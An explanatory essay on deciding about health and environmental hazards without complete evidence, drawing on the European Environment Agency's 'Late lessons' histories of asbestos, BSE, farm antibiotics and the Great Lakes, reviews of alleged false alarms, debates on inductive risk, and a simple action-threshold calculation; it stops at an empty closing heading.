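# Making safety decisions on incomplete data without paralysis by analysis

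## What is paralysis by analysis?

Paralysis by analysis is the failure to act in time because people keep asking for more information when they already know enough to justify acting. It matters most in safety decisions, because people deciding about a drug, a chemical or a new technology rarely have complete evidence when the decision is due, and harm may continue while they wait. People can also make the opposite mistake, which is harmful too, by acting on a suspected danger that turns out to be small or nonexistent.

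The 1854 cholera outbreak in London is a simple example of an urgent decision made without proof. Between 31 August and 9 September, about 500 people died in the parish of St James. John Snow, a physician who had argued since 1849 that contaminated water spread the disease, found that nearly all of the 83 people who died around Golden Square in the first six days had drawn water from one pump, in Broad Street. On 7 September he recommended disabling the pump, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. Snow had not yet finished his larger comparison of two water companies, one of which supplied sewage-polluted water. The Royal College of Physicians had rejected his theory as "untenable", most experts blamed the air, and Robert Koch did not announce discovering the cholera bacterium until 1884.

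*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) defends the decision by comparing the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Removing the pump handle would have angered and inconvenienced residents if Snow was wrong, but waiting would have let more people drink infected water if he was right. The outbreak was already declining when the handle came off, so the episode is poor evidence of how many lives the measure saved. It better illustrates the reasoning, which would have been just as sound if the water had turned out to be clean.

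### The twelfth lesson

"Avoid paralysis by analysis" is the last lesson in the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the same 2001 report. The agency had asked specialists to write histories of fourteen hazards, including asbestos, and to date the first credible warning and the main responses in each. Effective action often came decades after the first warning. According to most of the lessons that the editors drew from this, decision-makers should learn more, for example by monitoring for longer or by consulting other disciplines and local people. The twelfth lesson limits the other eleven, because it holds that decision-makers should act to reduce potential harm once they have "reasonable grounds for concern", a phrase that also appears in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000).

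The agency names two causes of paralysis, information overload and lack of political will. Its example of overload is the pollution of the North American Great Lakes, where investigators started from visible damage to health and wildlife and looked for the chemicals responsible. As more disciplines joined in, the grounds for regulating any single chemical became less certain. When investigators instead start from a chemical and look for harm, widening the inquiry tends to strengthen the case for regulating it, because they notice more possible effects.

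In the preface to the report by Harremoës and colleagues, the agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, says that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these case histories than a lack of information. He points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of inaction come later and fall on people who are harder to identify. His judgement is drawn from the case histories, and nobody has measured the effect. If he is right, further research will often fail to end a delay, because ignorance was not the main cause.

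Some calls for more research are justified. The European Environment Agency concludes that more or better-aimed research earlier on would have reduced the eventual costs of asbestos and BSE ("mad cow disease"). Research can also continue alongside protective measures. In 1969 the Swann Committee, a British expert panel on antibiotics in livestock, admitted the gaps in its knowledge but judged its assessment a sound enough basis for action, and warned that "the cry for more research" should not hold up its recommendations.

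The agency concedes that whether a delay looks like paralysis or like a "prudent and careful evaluation" depends partly on what each group expects to gain or lose. In 1976, Norway accepted the research that linked sulphur emissions to acidified lakes and rivers, but the United Kingdom, a source of those emissions, did not acknowledge the causal link until 1985. A critic who calls a delay paralysis therefore has to show not only that it was long, but also that the existing evidence already justified a particular measure, given the consequences of being wrong in each direction.

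### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The usefulness of further study depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. The *Conclusions* to the European Environment Agency's 2001 report distinguish three conditions that people commonly call "uncertainty".

Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities. Asbestos has been an example since about 1965. Its dust causes lung disease and cancers at rates epidemiologists can estimate. Under *uncertainty*, people know what might happen but don't have enough evidence to assign probabilities. The agency's example is feeding antibiotics to farm animals. In 1969 experts already expected this to encourage resistant bacteria in humans, but they couldn't say how likely or extensive the effect would be. Under *ignorance*, there are possible outcomes that no one has thought of. Before 1974 no one had proposed that chlorofluorocarbons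 (CFCs), the apparently harmless gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, so no risk assessment could have included that possibility.

One substance can be in several of these conditions at once. The agency dates the end of ignorance about mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest and abdomen caused by asbestos, to 1959. By then, doctors had known for decades that asbestos also scarred the lungs, but that knowledge didn't show whether it caused other harms.

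Research can sometimes turn uncertainty into risk by supplying the missing probabilities. It is much less dependable against ignorance, because nobody can design a study of an effect that nobody has imagined. People can still look for properties that would make any surprise worse. CFCs, for example, were new to nature, persisted for a long time and spread around the globe, and chemists knew enough about their persistence from the start to see that any problem would take many years to go away. Long-term monitoring also helps, as does keeping several competing technologies in use, so that a hidden fault in one does less damage. Research uncovers some gaps in knowledge as it closes others, as David Gee points out in *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the second volume (2013) of the European Environment Agency's report. Anyone who waits until the uncertainty has gone may therefore wait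 indefinitely.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A *false alarm* is protective action against a danger that proves not to exist. A *missed danger* is inaction against a danger that proves real. Regulators often call them false positives and false negatives. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, define a regulatory false alarm more strictly. An authority must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the activity did not pose that risk. This definition excludes scares that led to no regulation and cases that scientists still dispute.

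With a given body of evidence, a decision-maker can reduce one of the two errors only by accepting more of the other. Researchers commonly start by assuming that there is no effect, and they report one only if chance alone would produce such a striking result less than once in 20 times, or once in 100. Suppose a survey tests whether a pollutant has increased, and a real increase would be twice the survey's standard error, the typical size of its chance fluctuations. If the errors are normally distributed and the test is only for increases, researchers using the 1-in-20 standard will miss a real increase about 36 per cent of the time. Tightening the standard to 1 in 100 makes false alarms five times rarer but raises the miss rate to about 63 per cent.

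Better data can reduce both errors, which is the legitimate argument for further study. Four times as many samples would halve the standard error, and the survey would then miss fewer than 5 per cent of real increases even at the 1-in-100 standard. However, the extra samples cost money, and harm may occur while researchers collect them.

Scientific convention leans towards avoiding false alarms. That suits a laboratory, where a false finding can mislead other researchers and a missed effect can often wait for the next experiment, but in public health a missed effect may mean deaths. When policy follows the same convention, according to the European Environment Agency, "not being wrong is more important than being safe". However, all fourteen of the agency's histories are of missed dangers. Harremoës and colleagues report that they invited industry representatives to submit false alarms and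 that no suitable example emerged. Histories selected in this way can show how warnings get ignored, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a warning should be acted on.

The same arithmetic explains the difference between "no evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm". How reassuring it is when a study finds no harm depends on how likely the study was to detect harm if there was any. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the pollutant has increased. If the smaller survey finds no increase at the 1-in-100 standard, they should still put the chance at about 39 per cent. If the larger survey finds none at the same standard, they should put it below 5 per cent.

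The absence of evidence means almost nothing if nobody has looked for any. Veterinary scientists identified BSE in British cattle in 1986, and the agriculture ministry based its early position on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves. Research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Meanwhile, the government kept citing the absence of evidence "when no evidence was actually being sought", as the European Environment Agency puts it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer guards against this mistake by asking for strong positive evidence before it classes a substance as probably not carcinogenic. Hansen and Tickner found only one substance that had met this test.

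### Levels of proof

If neither error is always worse, no single standard of evidence is right for every decision. The European Environment Agency therefore ranked familiar standards from proof beyond reasonable doubt down to scientific suspicion. Gee's 2013 version has more levels and gives a probability range for each. The table shows a selection of these levels.

| Strength of evidence | Probability | Examples of use |
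|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 90–99% | "Beyond all reasonable doubt": criminal law; a manufacturer's evidence that a suspected substance is safe, Swedish chemicals law of 1973 |
| Strong | 65–90% | "Sufficient scientific evidence": a health-based trade restriction under World Trade Organization rules |
| Moderate | 33–65% | "Balance of evidence": the UN climate panel's assessments of 1995 and 2001; "reasonable grounds for concern": the European Commission in 2000 |
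| Weak | 10–33% | "Scientific suspicion of risk": a regulator's evidence for restricting a substance, Swedish chemicals law of 1973 |
| Very weak | 1–10% | "Low risk": household fire insurance |

The percentages are best taken as rough illustrations. Gee also places civil courts in the moderate band, but they ordinarily require a claim to be more likely true than not, and a probability of 33 per cent would fail that test. The 2001 version ranked "reasonable grounds for concern" one level below "balance of evidence", whereas the 2013 version puts both in the same band.

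The Swedish law appears at both ends because it set different standards for regulators and manufacturers. A regulator could restrict a substance on scientific suspicion, but a manufacturer who wanted to clear a suspected substance had to show it was safe beyond reasonable doubt. If a chemical had, say, a one-in-five chance of being harmful, the regulator had enough evidence to restrict it, and the manufacturer could not prevent that. The party with the burden of proof usually loses when the evidence is middling, so the choice of who bears it can decide a case before anyone weighs the data.

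The level of proof can also determine the size of a response. Under a 1984 compensation scheme for British Nuclear Fuels workers, those who fell ill received partial compensation if the probability that radiation had caused their illness was 20 to 50 per cent, and full compensation if it was higher. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill had recommended a similar approach to public health in 1965, in a passage quoted by the European Environment Agency. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because little would be lost if the suspicion were wrong. Fair evidence might justify replacing an oil suspected of causing cancer in a workplace. Bradford Hill wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home or give up cigarettes. People can therefore agree on the scientific findings and still disagree about whether to act. The European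 Environment Agency calls the choice of level a political decision, because it changes who bears the consequences when the decision proves wrong.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn this reasoning into a rule. It developed in West Germany in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, when scientists and officials were trying to deal with dying forests before they knew the cause. The usual statement of its weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, if a threat is serious or the damage could be irreversible, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

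The Science & Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records a strong wording of the principle from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others. The participants agreed that when an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They added that the activity's proponent, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

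The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls the Rio wording the weaker claim because it only rules out uncertainty as a reason for inaction. An official violates it by refusing to act until the science is certain, but not by comparing the options and deciding that a measure costs too much for what it would prevent. The Wingspread wording creates a duty to act, drops the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible, and does not mention cost, which is why it attracts most of the objections to the principle. The twelfth lesson lies between the two, since it requires decision-makers to act, but only on reasonable grounds.

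The European Commission also took a middle position in 2000. It accepted taking measures before all the scientific knowledge is available, but allowed that "the right answer may be not to act", and it declined to make reversing the burden of proof a general rule. The Commission said measures should be proportionate, take into account the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and be open to review as new data arrive. It set no expiry date, so a measure may stand as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk is still too high for the level of protection that society has chosen. A provisional measure could therefore become permanent simply because nobody did the research, so the Commission also wanted it to be possible to make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

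## What has waiting for proof cost, and how often were early alarms false?

British officials received a credible warning about asbestos in 1898 and adopted a full ban in 1998. Harremoës and colleagues record what officials knew at several points between those dates, and describe similar delays over BSE, farm antibiotics and chemicals in the Great Lakes. Researchers have examined a separate set of 88 alleged false alarms to find out how often early alarms are wrong.

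### Asbestos

Commercial mining of white asbestos began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, named asbestos work among four dusty trades that posed an "easily demonstrated danger" to workers' health. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Deane explained that stronger proof was missing because reliable death statistics for a single factory were "practically unattainable" in the time inspectors had. Her report circulated widely among policymakers, and nobody acted on it, though nobody had refuted it.

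In 1906 the physician Montague Murray told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of ten people from one asbestos workroom. The inquiry did not check the claim or examine the factory's other workers. Murray said that factories now took more care over dust, which made the disease less likely, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. In the same year a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. The British Factory Department looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence for further action. By 1918, however, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. They may have needed less proof because they stood to lose money by waiting.

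The first health study of asbestos workers did not appear until 1930. Two British inspectors, Merewether and Price, examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of those employed for 20 years or more and in none of those employed for less than four. The true rate was probably higher, because they examined only current employees and some sick workers had already left. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

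Evidence of cancer followed. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a Rochdale factory had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported past asbestos exposure in 45 of 47 people with mesothelioma, some of whom had merely played on waste dumps as children. Britain's revised limits of 1969 still took no account of cancer. France banned asbestos in 1997, Britain adopted its ban the next year, and the European Union gave its members until 2005. (The United States had tried in 1989, but a court overturned most of that ban.)

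Waiting longer did not produce the missing proof, because asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure begins. By the time doctors could measure the harm from a given level of dust, factories had usually reduced it, and manufacturers could say that the evidence came from obsolete conditions. Checking whether the new level was safe would take several more decades, so an official who insisted on proof about current conditions could never have acted in time. Harremoës and colleagues call this the "latency lacuna". Murray's reassurance in 1906 was an early example. In 1964 researchers who had studied the Rochdale workers were still suggesting that the hazards might have been "completely eliminated".

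Estimates from 1999 predicted about 250,000 mesothelioma cases in the European Union over the following 35 years, and between 250,000 and 400,000 deaths when lung cancer and asbestosis were included. Earlier action on asbestos would not have prevented all of them. A Dutch study from the same year tried to isolate the harm caused by delay, although Greenpeace, which was not neutral, had commissioned it. The study compared the Dutch ban of 1993 with a ban in 1965, by which time most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. The earlier ban would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims, compared with the 52,600 expected between 1969 and 2030.

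Asbestos also saved lives, as fireproofing and in vehicle brakes, but a ban would have sacrificed less than *The Lancet* assumed in 1967, when it called it "ludicrous" to outlaw the material in all circumstances. Many US oil refineries were using mineral wool as insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and by the 1970s substitutes existed for most uses.

### BSE in Britain

British officials had much less time to decide about BSE, and they limited what anyone could learn about it. The agriculture ministry was responsible for both promoting farming and protecting consumers. Its vets recognised that the disease might infect people as soon as they diagnosed the first cattle in 1986. In early 1988 a senior official wrote that there was no evidence of human infection, "but we cannot say there is no risk". The ministry nevertheless restricted information even within its own veterinary service, and it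 told the Chief Medical Officer about the disease only in March 1988, 17 months after learning of it.

Eradicating the disease would have meant slaughtering almost the entire national herd, at a cost of £12–15 billion. Keeping visibly sick animals out of food would have cost about £1.5 million in compensation for the roughly 1,200 cases recorded by mid-1988. People ate most of those animals. Officials recommended the cheaper measure in February 1988, but the minister, John MacGregor, refused because he saw no savings to pay for it and thought it would damage exports. The government gave way in June, when a new expert committee insisted on the measure at its first meeting. The evidence was weak then and may not have justified spending billions, but it easily justified spending £1.5 million.

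Later measures were also slow or partial. In June 1988 the ministry banned giving cattle, sheep and other ruminants feed that contained the remains of cattle and sheep. Pigs and poultry could still eat this feed, and it contaminated cattle feed for about six years. The ministry banned cattle brains and certain other offal from human food in November 1989. Between mid-1988 and the end of 1989, people ate an estimated 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the disease's incubation period.

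Public reassurance made further precautions harder. In May 1990 the government's expert advisers warned that nobody could say categorically that there was no risk to humans. The following month the agriculture minister told Parliament that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". Any new restriction would have cast doubt on such statements. Officials had already faced this problem in September 1989, when they discussed meat stripped from the bone by machine, which could contain infectious nerve tissue. They "agreed not to raise it", because a ban would have drawn attention to other risky tissues that they did not plan to remove. Abattoirs heard the reassurances too, and when inspectors made unannounced visits in 1995, they found 48 per cent breaking the offal rules.

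The ministry favoured the theory that cattle had caught a harmless form of scrapie, a sheep disease. The European Environment Agency points out that experiments on whether scrapie could infect cattle began only in 1996. By then other evidence had undermined the theory. From 1990 scientists found that domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie, could catch BSE from food. In 1995 doctors began to find variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease, in unusually young patients, and experiments in the next two years linked it to BSE.

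About 180 people in Britain have died of vCJD, far fewer than many scientists feared in the 1990s. The lower toll does not show that the early decisions were right, because in 1988 nobody had any basis for expecting so few deaths.

### Antibiotics on farms

In 1969, the Swann Committee advised acting on antibiotic resistance without waiting for more research. Its advice was influential at first, but regulators diluted it over the following decades. Specialists quoted by the European Environment Agency say the regulators gave too much weight to what scientists knew precisely and too little to what was unknown. Researchers did not follow up the committee's concerns about resistance until the 1990s. For many years, neither Britain nor any other country created the single body the committee had proposed to oversee antibiotics in medicine, farming and food.

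Swedish farmers cut back on antibiotics before the law required it and kept their animals healthy and growing by other methods. Their experience provided some of the missing evidence by showing that farmers could manage without routine antibiotics, which laboratory work on resistance could not show. The European Union ended the use of antibiotics to promote growth in 2006, 37 years after the committee reported.

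Deaths from antibiotic resistance bred on farms are much harder to estimate than deaths from asbestos, because doctors' use of antibiotics also breeds resistance and a patient's infection can rarely be traced to one use or the other. If the British government had waited for a reliable count of deaths due to farming, it might have waited forever. The committee had avoided this problem by stating whether action should come before or after further research, and the European Environment Agency recommends that all hazard assessments do the same.

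### The Great Lakes

Governments around the North American Great Lakes dealt with some chemicals fairly quickly and then stalled over the rest. The United States suspended the pesticides DDT in 1972 and dieldrin in 1973, and Canada banned both. Pollution levels fell markedly between about 1975 and the early 1980s, and bald eagles began to recover. In 1978 the two countries agreed that discharges of persistent toxic substances should be "virtually eliminated". But old dumps and lake sediments still contained large amounts of PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals used mainly in electrical equipment. Removing the PCBs would be expensive, and in the 1980s officials demanded proof of cause and effect before they would pay.

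As the inquiry widened, some experts argued that the lakes were too complex for anyone to blame a particular chemical. Michael Gilbertson, who wrote this history for Harremoës and colleagues, observes that the argument suited those who did not want to fund the clean-up. Other scientists responded by combining evidence from wildlife, laboratory animals and people to test one chemical at a time. One group followed children whose mothers had eaten fish from Lake Michigan. At age 11, the children with the highest exposure to PCBs before birth scored more than six IQ points below the comparison group and were twice as likely to be at least two years behind in reading comprehension. A second study, near Lake Ontario, replicated the first study's finding of behavioural effects in newborns, but not its finding of lower birth weight. Both studies were observational, so other differences between the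 families may explain part of the results.

Mary O'Brien, an advocate of precaution, also criticized this work from the opposite direction, objecting in 1994 that collecting evidence until the cause is certain is not precautionary. However, restricting the wrong chemical protects nobody. The European Environment Agency answers that governments may legitimately keep a restriction while scientists resolve doubts about the cause, but not after research has cleared the chemical.

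By 2000 Gilbertson considered the causal link proven, yet governments were still reluctant to pay, so missing evidence cannot have been the main obstacle. Cost estimates from a 1989 study of four large dumps beside the Niagara River suggest that the obstacle was financial. Removing and destroying the waste would have cost about $1.2 billion over 15 years. Leaving it there would have cost society more than $1 billion over 35 years, but $16 billion over 100 years. Anyone who looked only a few decades ahead had little financial reason to act, however good the toxicology was.

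### Manufactured doubt

Some companies have also created doubt deliberately. The tobacco industry is the best-documented case, because lawsuits and leaks exposed its internal papers. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, seven tobacco companies ran a scheme called Operation Berkshire in the 1970s, working through national trade associations to promote controversy over whether smoking was harmful. Wallace (2009), in *Big Tobacco and the human genome*, describes how the industry, from the 1950s, promoted the idea that only a genetically predisposed minority of smokers get lung cancer. Most smokers had less reason to quit if they believed this, and identifying the minority would require a long research programme.

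In a 1976 essay, S. J. Green, then head of research at British American Tobacco and a member of its board, criticised the tobacco industry's position on whether smoking causes disease. *What the BAT chief scientist had to say about causality half a century ago* (Glantz, 2026) reprints the main passages. Green explained that companies denied that smoking caused disease in anyone so that they could deny in court that their product had injured a particular person. He wrote that the industry had "retreated behind impossible demands for 'scientific proof'", although legal and political action had never required such proof.

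Green's argument depends on the difference between a population and an individual. If smoking makes lung cancer ten times as likely, about nine in ten lung cancers among smokers would not have occurred without smoking, but a doctor cannot tell which ones. That uncertainty matters in a lawsuit over one patient's illness, but it is no reason to doubt that fewer people would die if fewer smoked. Green concluded that evidence about large groups was the right basis for social policy.

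Other industries have made similar demands. In 1967 a Shell scientist argued that there was too little quantitative data to establish "precise relationships" between the company's pesticides and the decline of birds of prey. British authorities had already begun restricting those pesticides in 1961 without such data. The directors of Turner Brothers, the asbestos company that asked Doll to study its workers, tried to suppress his findings on lung cancer. Some journal papers also have industry ties. Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, cites a 2017 review of tobacco papers published in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. Of the papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76 per cent had conclusions that served the industry's interests, and none had unfavourable ones.

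A company's motives are a reason to check its claims, but they cannot show that its product is dangerous. The maker of a harmless product would also ask regulators for better evidence. Demanding proof while avoiding the research that could provide it is more revealing. In the 1980s, scientists at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson advised colleagues at British American Tobacco to drop certain areas of research, including inhalation.

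### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution have compiled lists of their own, full of scares that they consider baseless. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, set out to check them, and Hansen and Tickner later updated the work for the European Environment Agency. The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 cases, most of them from just four earlier works. They compared each case with the conclusions of international scientific panels, then national ones, and turned to individual studies where no panel had reported. They also checked whether any authority had actually imposed a measure. Their full list gives these totals:

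| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unresolved ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The swine flu alarm began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–1919, and new flu strains had always caused major epidemics. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole US population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme. They did so after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths.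 The syndrome was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The feared epidemic never came. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost about $225 million.

Hansen and Tickner are reluctant to call the decision a mistake, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. But one member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested an intermediate option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. The committee hardly discussed this, apparently because its leading members thought distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, since in the 1957 pandemic people had received only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. Before vaccinations started, a British experiment in which six volunteers caught at most a mild illness gave officials a reason to reconsider, but they went ahead.

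The other three cases have little in common with swine flu or with each other. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that caused cancer in rats did not apply to humans, but the labels stayed for more than 20 years. In 1968 US regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and they approved no new uses of food irradiation until the early 1980s. International reviews have since found irradiated food safe for consumers. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to return. The blight returned but did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

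Hansen and Tickner say these errors had mainly economic costs, except in the case of swine flu. This is doubtful for food irradiation, which kills bacteria that cause food poisoning. They reply that better hygiene could achieve the same result, but they have no complete estimate of how much illness the delay in using irradiation caused. They also don't count harm from alarms that never led to regulation. For example, the unfounded claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism led fewer British parents to have their children vaccinated, although no health agency restricted the vaccine.

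### Are false alarms really rare?

Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers found so few false alarms because they were too ready to call a risk real. For example, they did this when scientists knew of no safe level of exposure, or when an epidemiological study had reported an association that might not be causal. For dioxin, they relied on regulators' assumptions about how much contaminated soil children might swallow. Regulators often choose such assumptions to err on the side of safety, so the assumptions are not evidence that anyone has been harmed. Cox points out that, with criteria like these, even a risk that does not exist could count as real. The list gives this criticism some support, because it counts monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that US and European regulators still allow in food, as a real risk.

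Hansen and Tickner cite a published response to Cox and accept, more generally, that the classification involves judgement and that other researchers might count differently. They published the full list so that others could repeat the exercise, and they remain confident that genuine false alarms are few. Publishing the list does not answer Cox's objection, because the criteria behind it can still be poor.

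The definition of a false alarm also keeps the number low, because it requires "high confidence" that the danger did not exist, and studies that find no harm often cannot provide this. For example, when the smaller pollution survey described earlier found no increase, there was still a 39 per cent chance of a real one, which left 61 per cent confidence that there was none, below the 67 per cent required. Once a product has been off the market for years, its maker may also have little reason to pay for studies that could clear it. Saccharin and food irradiation met the standard partly because scientists had tested them exceptionally thoroughly.

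The result therefore depends heavily on the 32 unresolved cases. Together with the 28 real risks and four false alarms, they make 64 cases. False alarms would make up 6 per cent of these if every unresolved case proved to be a real risk, and 56 per cent if none did. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

Some of these cases have become clearer since. The list included claims that Teflon harms human health, and in 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed PFOA, a chemical long used in making Teflon, as carcinogenic to humans. That finding concerns the chemical, not the use of non-stick pans. By contrast, a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found, with moderate certainty, that using mobile phones does not increase the risk of brain cancer. BSE was a strange choice for the unresolved group, because in 2001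 Harremoës and colleagues had already described direct evidence linking it to vCJD.

Both collections of cases are also unrepresentative. The European Environment Agency chose well-known hazards for its histories, and hazards usually become well known because they have done great damage. The 88 cases came largely from authors who believed that regulators had gone too far. The review is a useful check on those authors' claims. Nearly a third of their supposed false alarms were real risks by the reviewers' criteria, including the destruction of the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, and Cox's objections do not apply to cases as well established as these. But Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, which neither collection can show. To compare the two errors fairly, researchers would have to start with all the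 warnings that scientists raised in a given period, including the many now forgotten, and follow each one to its outcome.

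## When is it better to act than to gather more evidence?

Even with a fair count of past false alarms and missed dangers, officials could not decide whether to act on a new warning without also considering how bad each mistake would be this time. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis *inductive risk*, a term that Carl Hempel introduced in 1965. They have mostly argued about who should weigh the consequences of being wrong, while statisticians and economists have worked out how to weigh them and when waiting for another study is justified.

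### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist who declares that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs to be surer than one who declares that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, so Rudner concluded that making value judgements is too.

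Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) argues that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a scientist tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child, so no single verdict on the batch can suit both. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist instead report how probable it is that the batch is safe, and that the vet and the doctor each combine this probability with the consequences of error in their own case.

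Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, and so has again decided that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view did not look much like ordinary science, since physics books state their laws without attaching probabilities to them.

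Jeffrey's division of labour is attractive for safety decisions because the person who tests a chemical seldom has authority to decide who should bear its risks. But Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that the division cannot be complete, because scientists also run inductive risks when they choose methods and classify data, before they have any probability to report. The people who use the results rarely see those choices.

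Douglas's main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years and mounted slices of the animals' organs on slides. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the request of the paper industry in 1990. Their tumour counts differed each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree how to classify some of the growths, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after that count.

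A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who calls them all cancerous. Scientists often prevent bias by hiding which animals received which dose, but this could not fully work here because the livers from the two higher doses, which had most of the doubtful growths, were visibly poisoned. The pathologists therefore knew which way their decisions would push the regulations, and Douglas argues that they had to consider the consequences of error.

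Douglas makes clear that this does not allow scientists to believe whatever they would like to be true. But officials who see only the final count cannot tell how the doubtful growths were classified, and they may add a margin of safety to figures that already contain one. The pathologists could have avoided this by reporting two totals, one with all the doubtful growths and one with none. This would have shown officials how much the count depended on the pathologists' judgement, and kept most of Jeffrey's division of labour.

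### The action threshold

Jeffrey's vet and doctor need to account for both how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. The standard method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. Jeffrey illustrated this with a skater deciding whether to trust the ice on a lake. When outcomes are measured as losses, the total is called the *expected loss*, and the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss.

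Suppose that a hazard is real with probability *p* and would then do an amount of harm *H*. A precaution that costs *C* would prevent all of the harm. People who take the precaution lose *C* whether or not the hazard is real. People who do nothing lose *H* if it is real and nothing if it is not, so their expected loss is *p* × *H*. The precaution is the better choice when *C* is less than *p* × *H*, which is the same as saying

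*p* > *C* / *H*

The ratio on the right is the *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting.

Suppose a suspected hazard has a 0.2 probability of being real. If real, it will do 10 units of harm a year for ten years. A precaution costs 1 unit a year and prevents all the harm. (A unit could be a million pounds, or any other measure that puts costs and harm on the same scale.) The threshold for acting is 1/10, or 0.1, and the probability is twice that. Never acting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, while taking the precaution for all ten years costs 10.

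In this example the precaution is the better choice even though it has an 80 per cent chance of proving unnecessary. It would still be the better choice at any probability above 10 per cent that the danger is real, so experts who disagree about whether that probability is 15 or 60 per cent have no reason to delay the precaution until they agree.

The formula needs adjusting when a precaution is imperfect. If it prevented only half the harm, the threshold would double to 0.2, and neither choice would be clearly better. If it had harmful side effects, as the 1976 swine flu vaccine did, they would count towards *C*. The formula also explains why the same evidence about BSE could justify one measure and not another. Slaughtering almost the whole herd would have cost at least 8,000 times as much as keeping visibly sick cattle out of food, so for any given amount of harm prevented, its threshold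 was at least 8,000 times higher.

Choosing the numbers is often harder than doing the arithmetic. People disagree about how to compare deaths with money, and the people who pay for a precaution are often not the ones it protects. Sometimes nobody can estimate *p* even roughly, and decision-makers then need other rules.

### What is a study worth?

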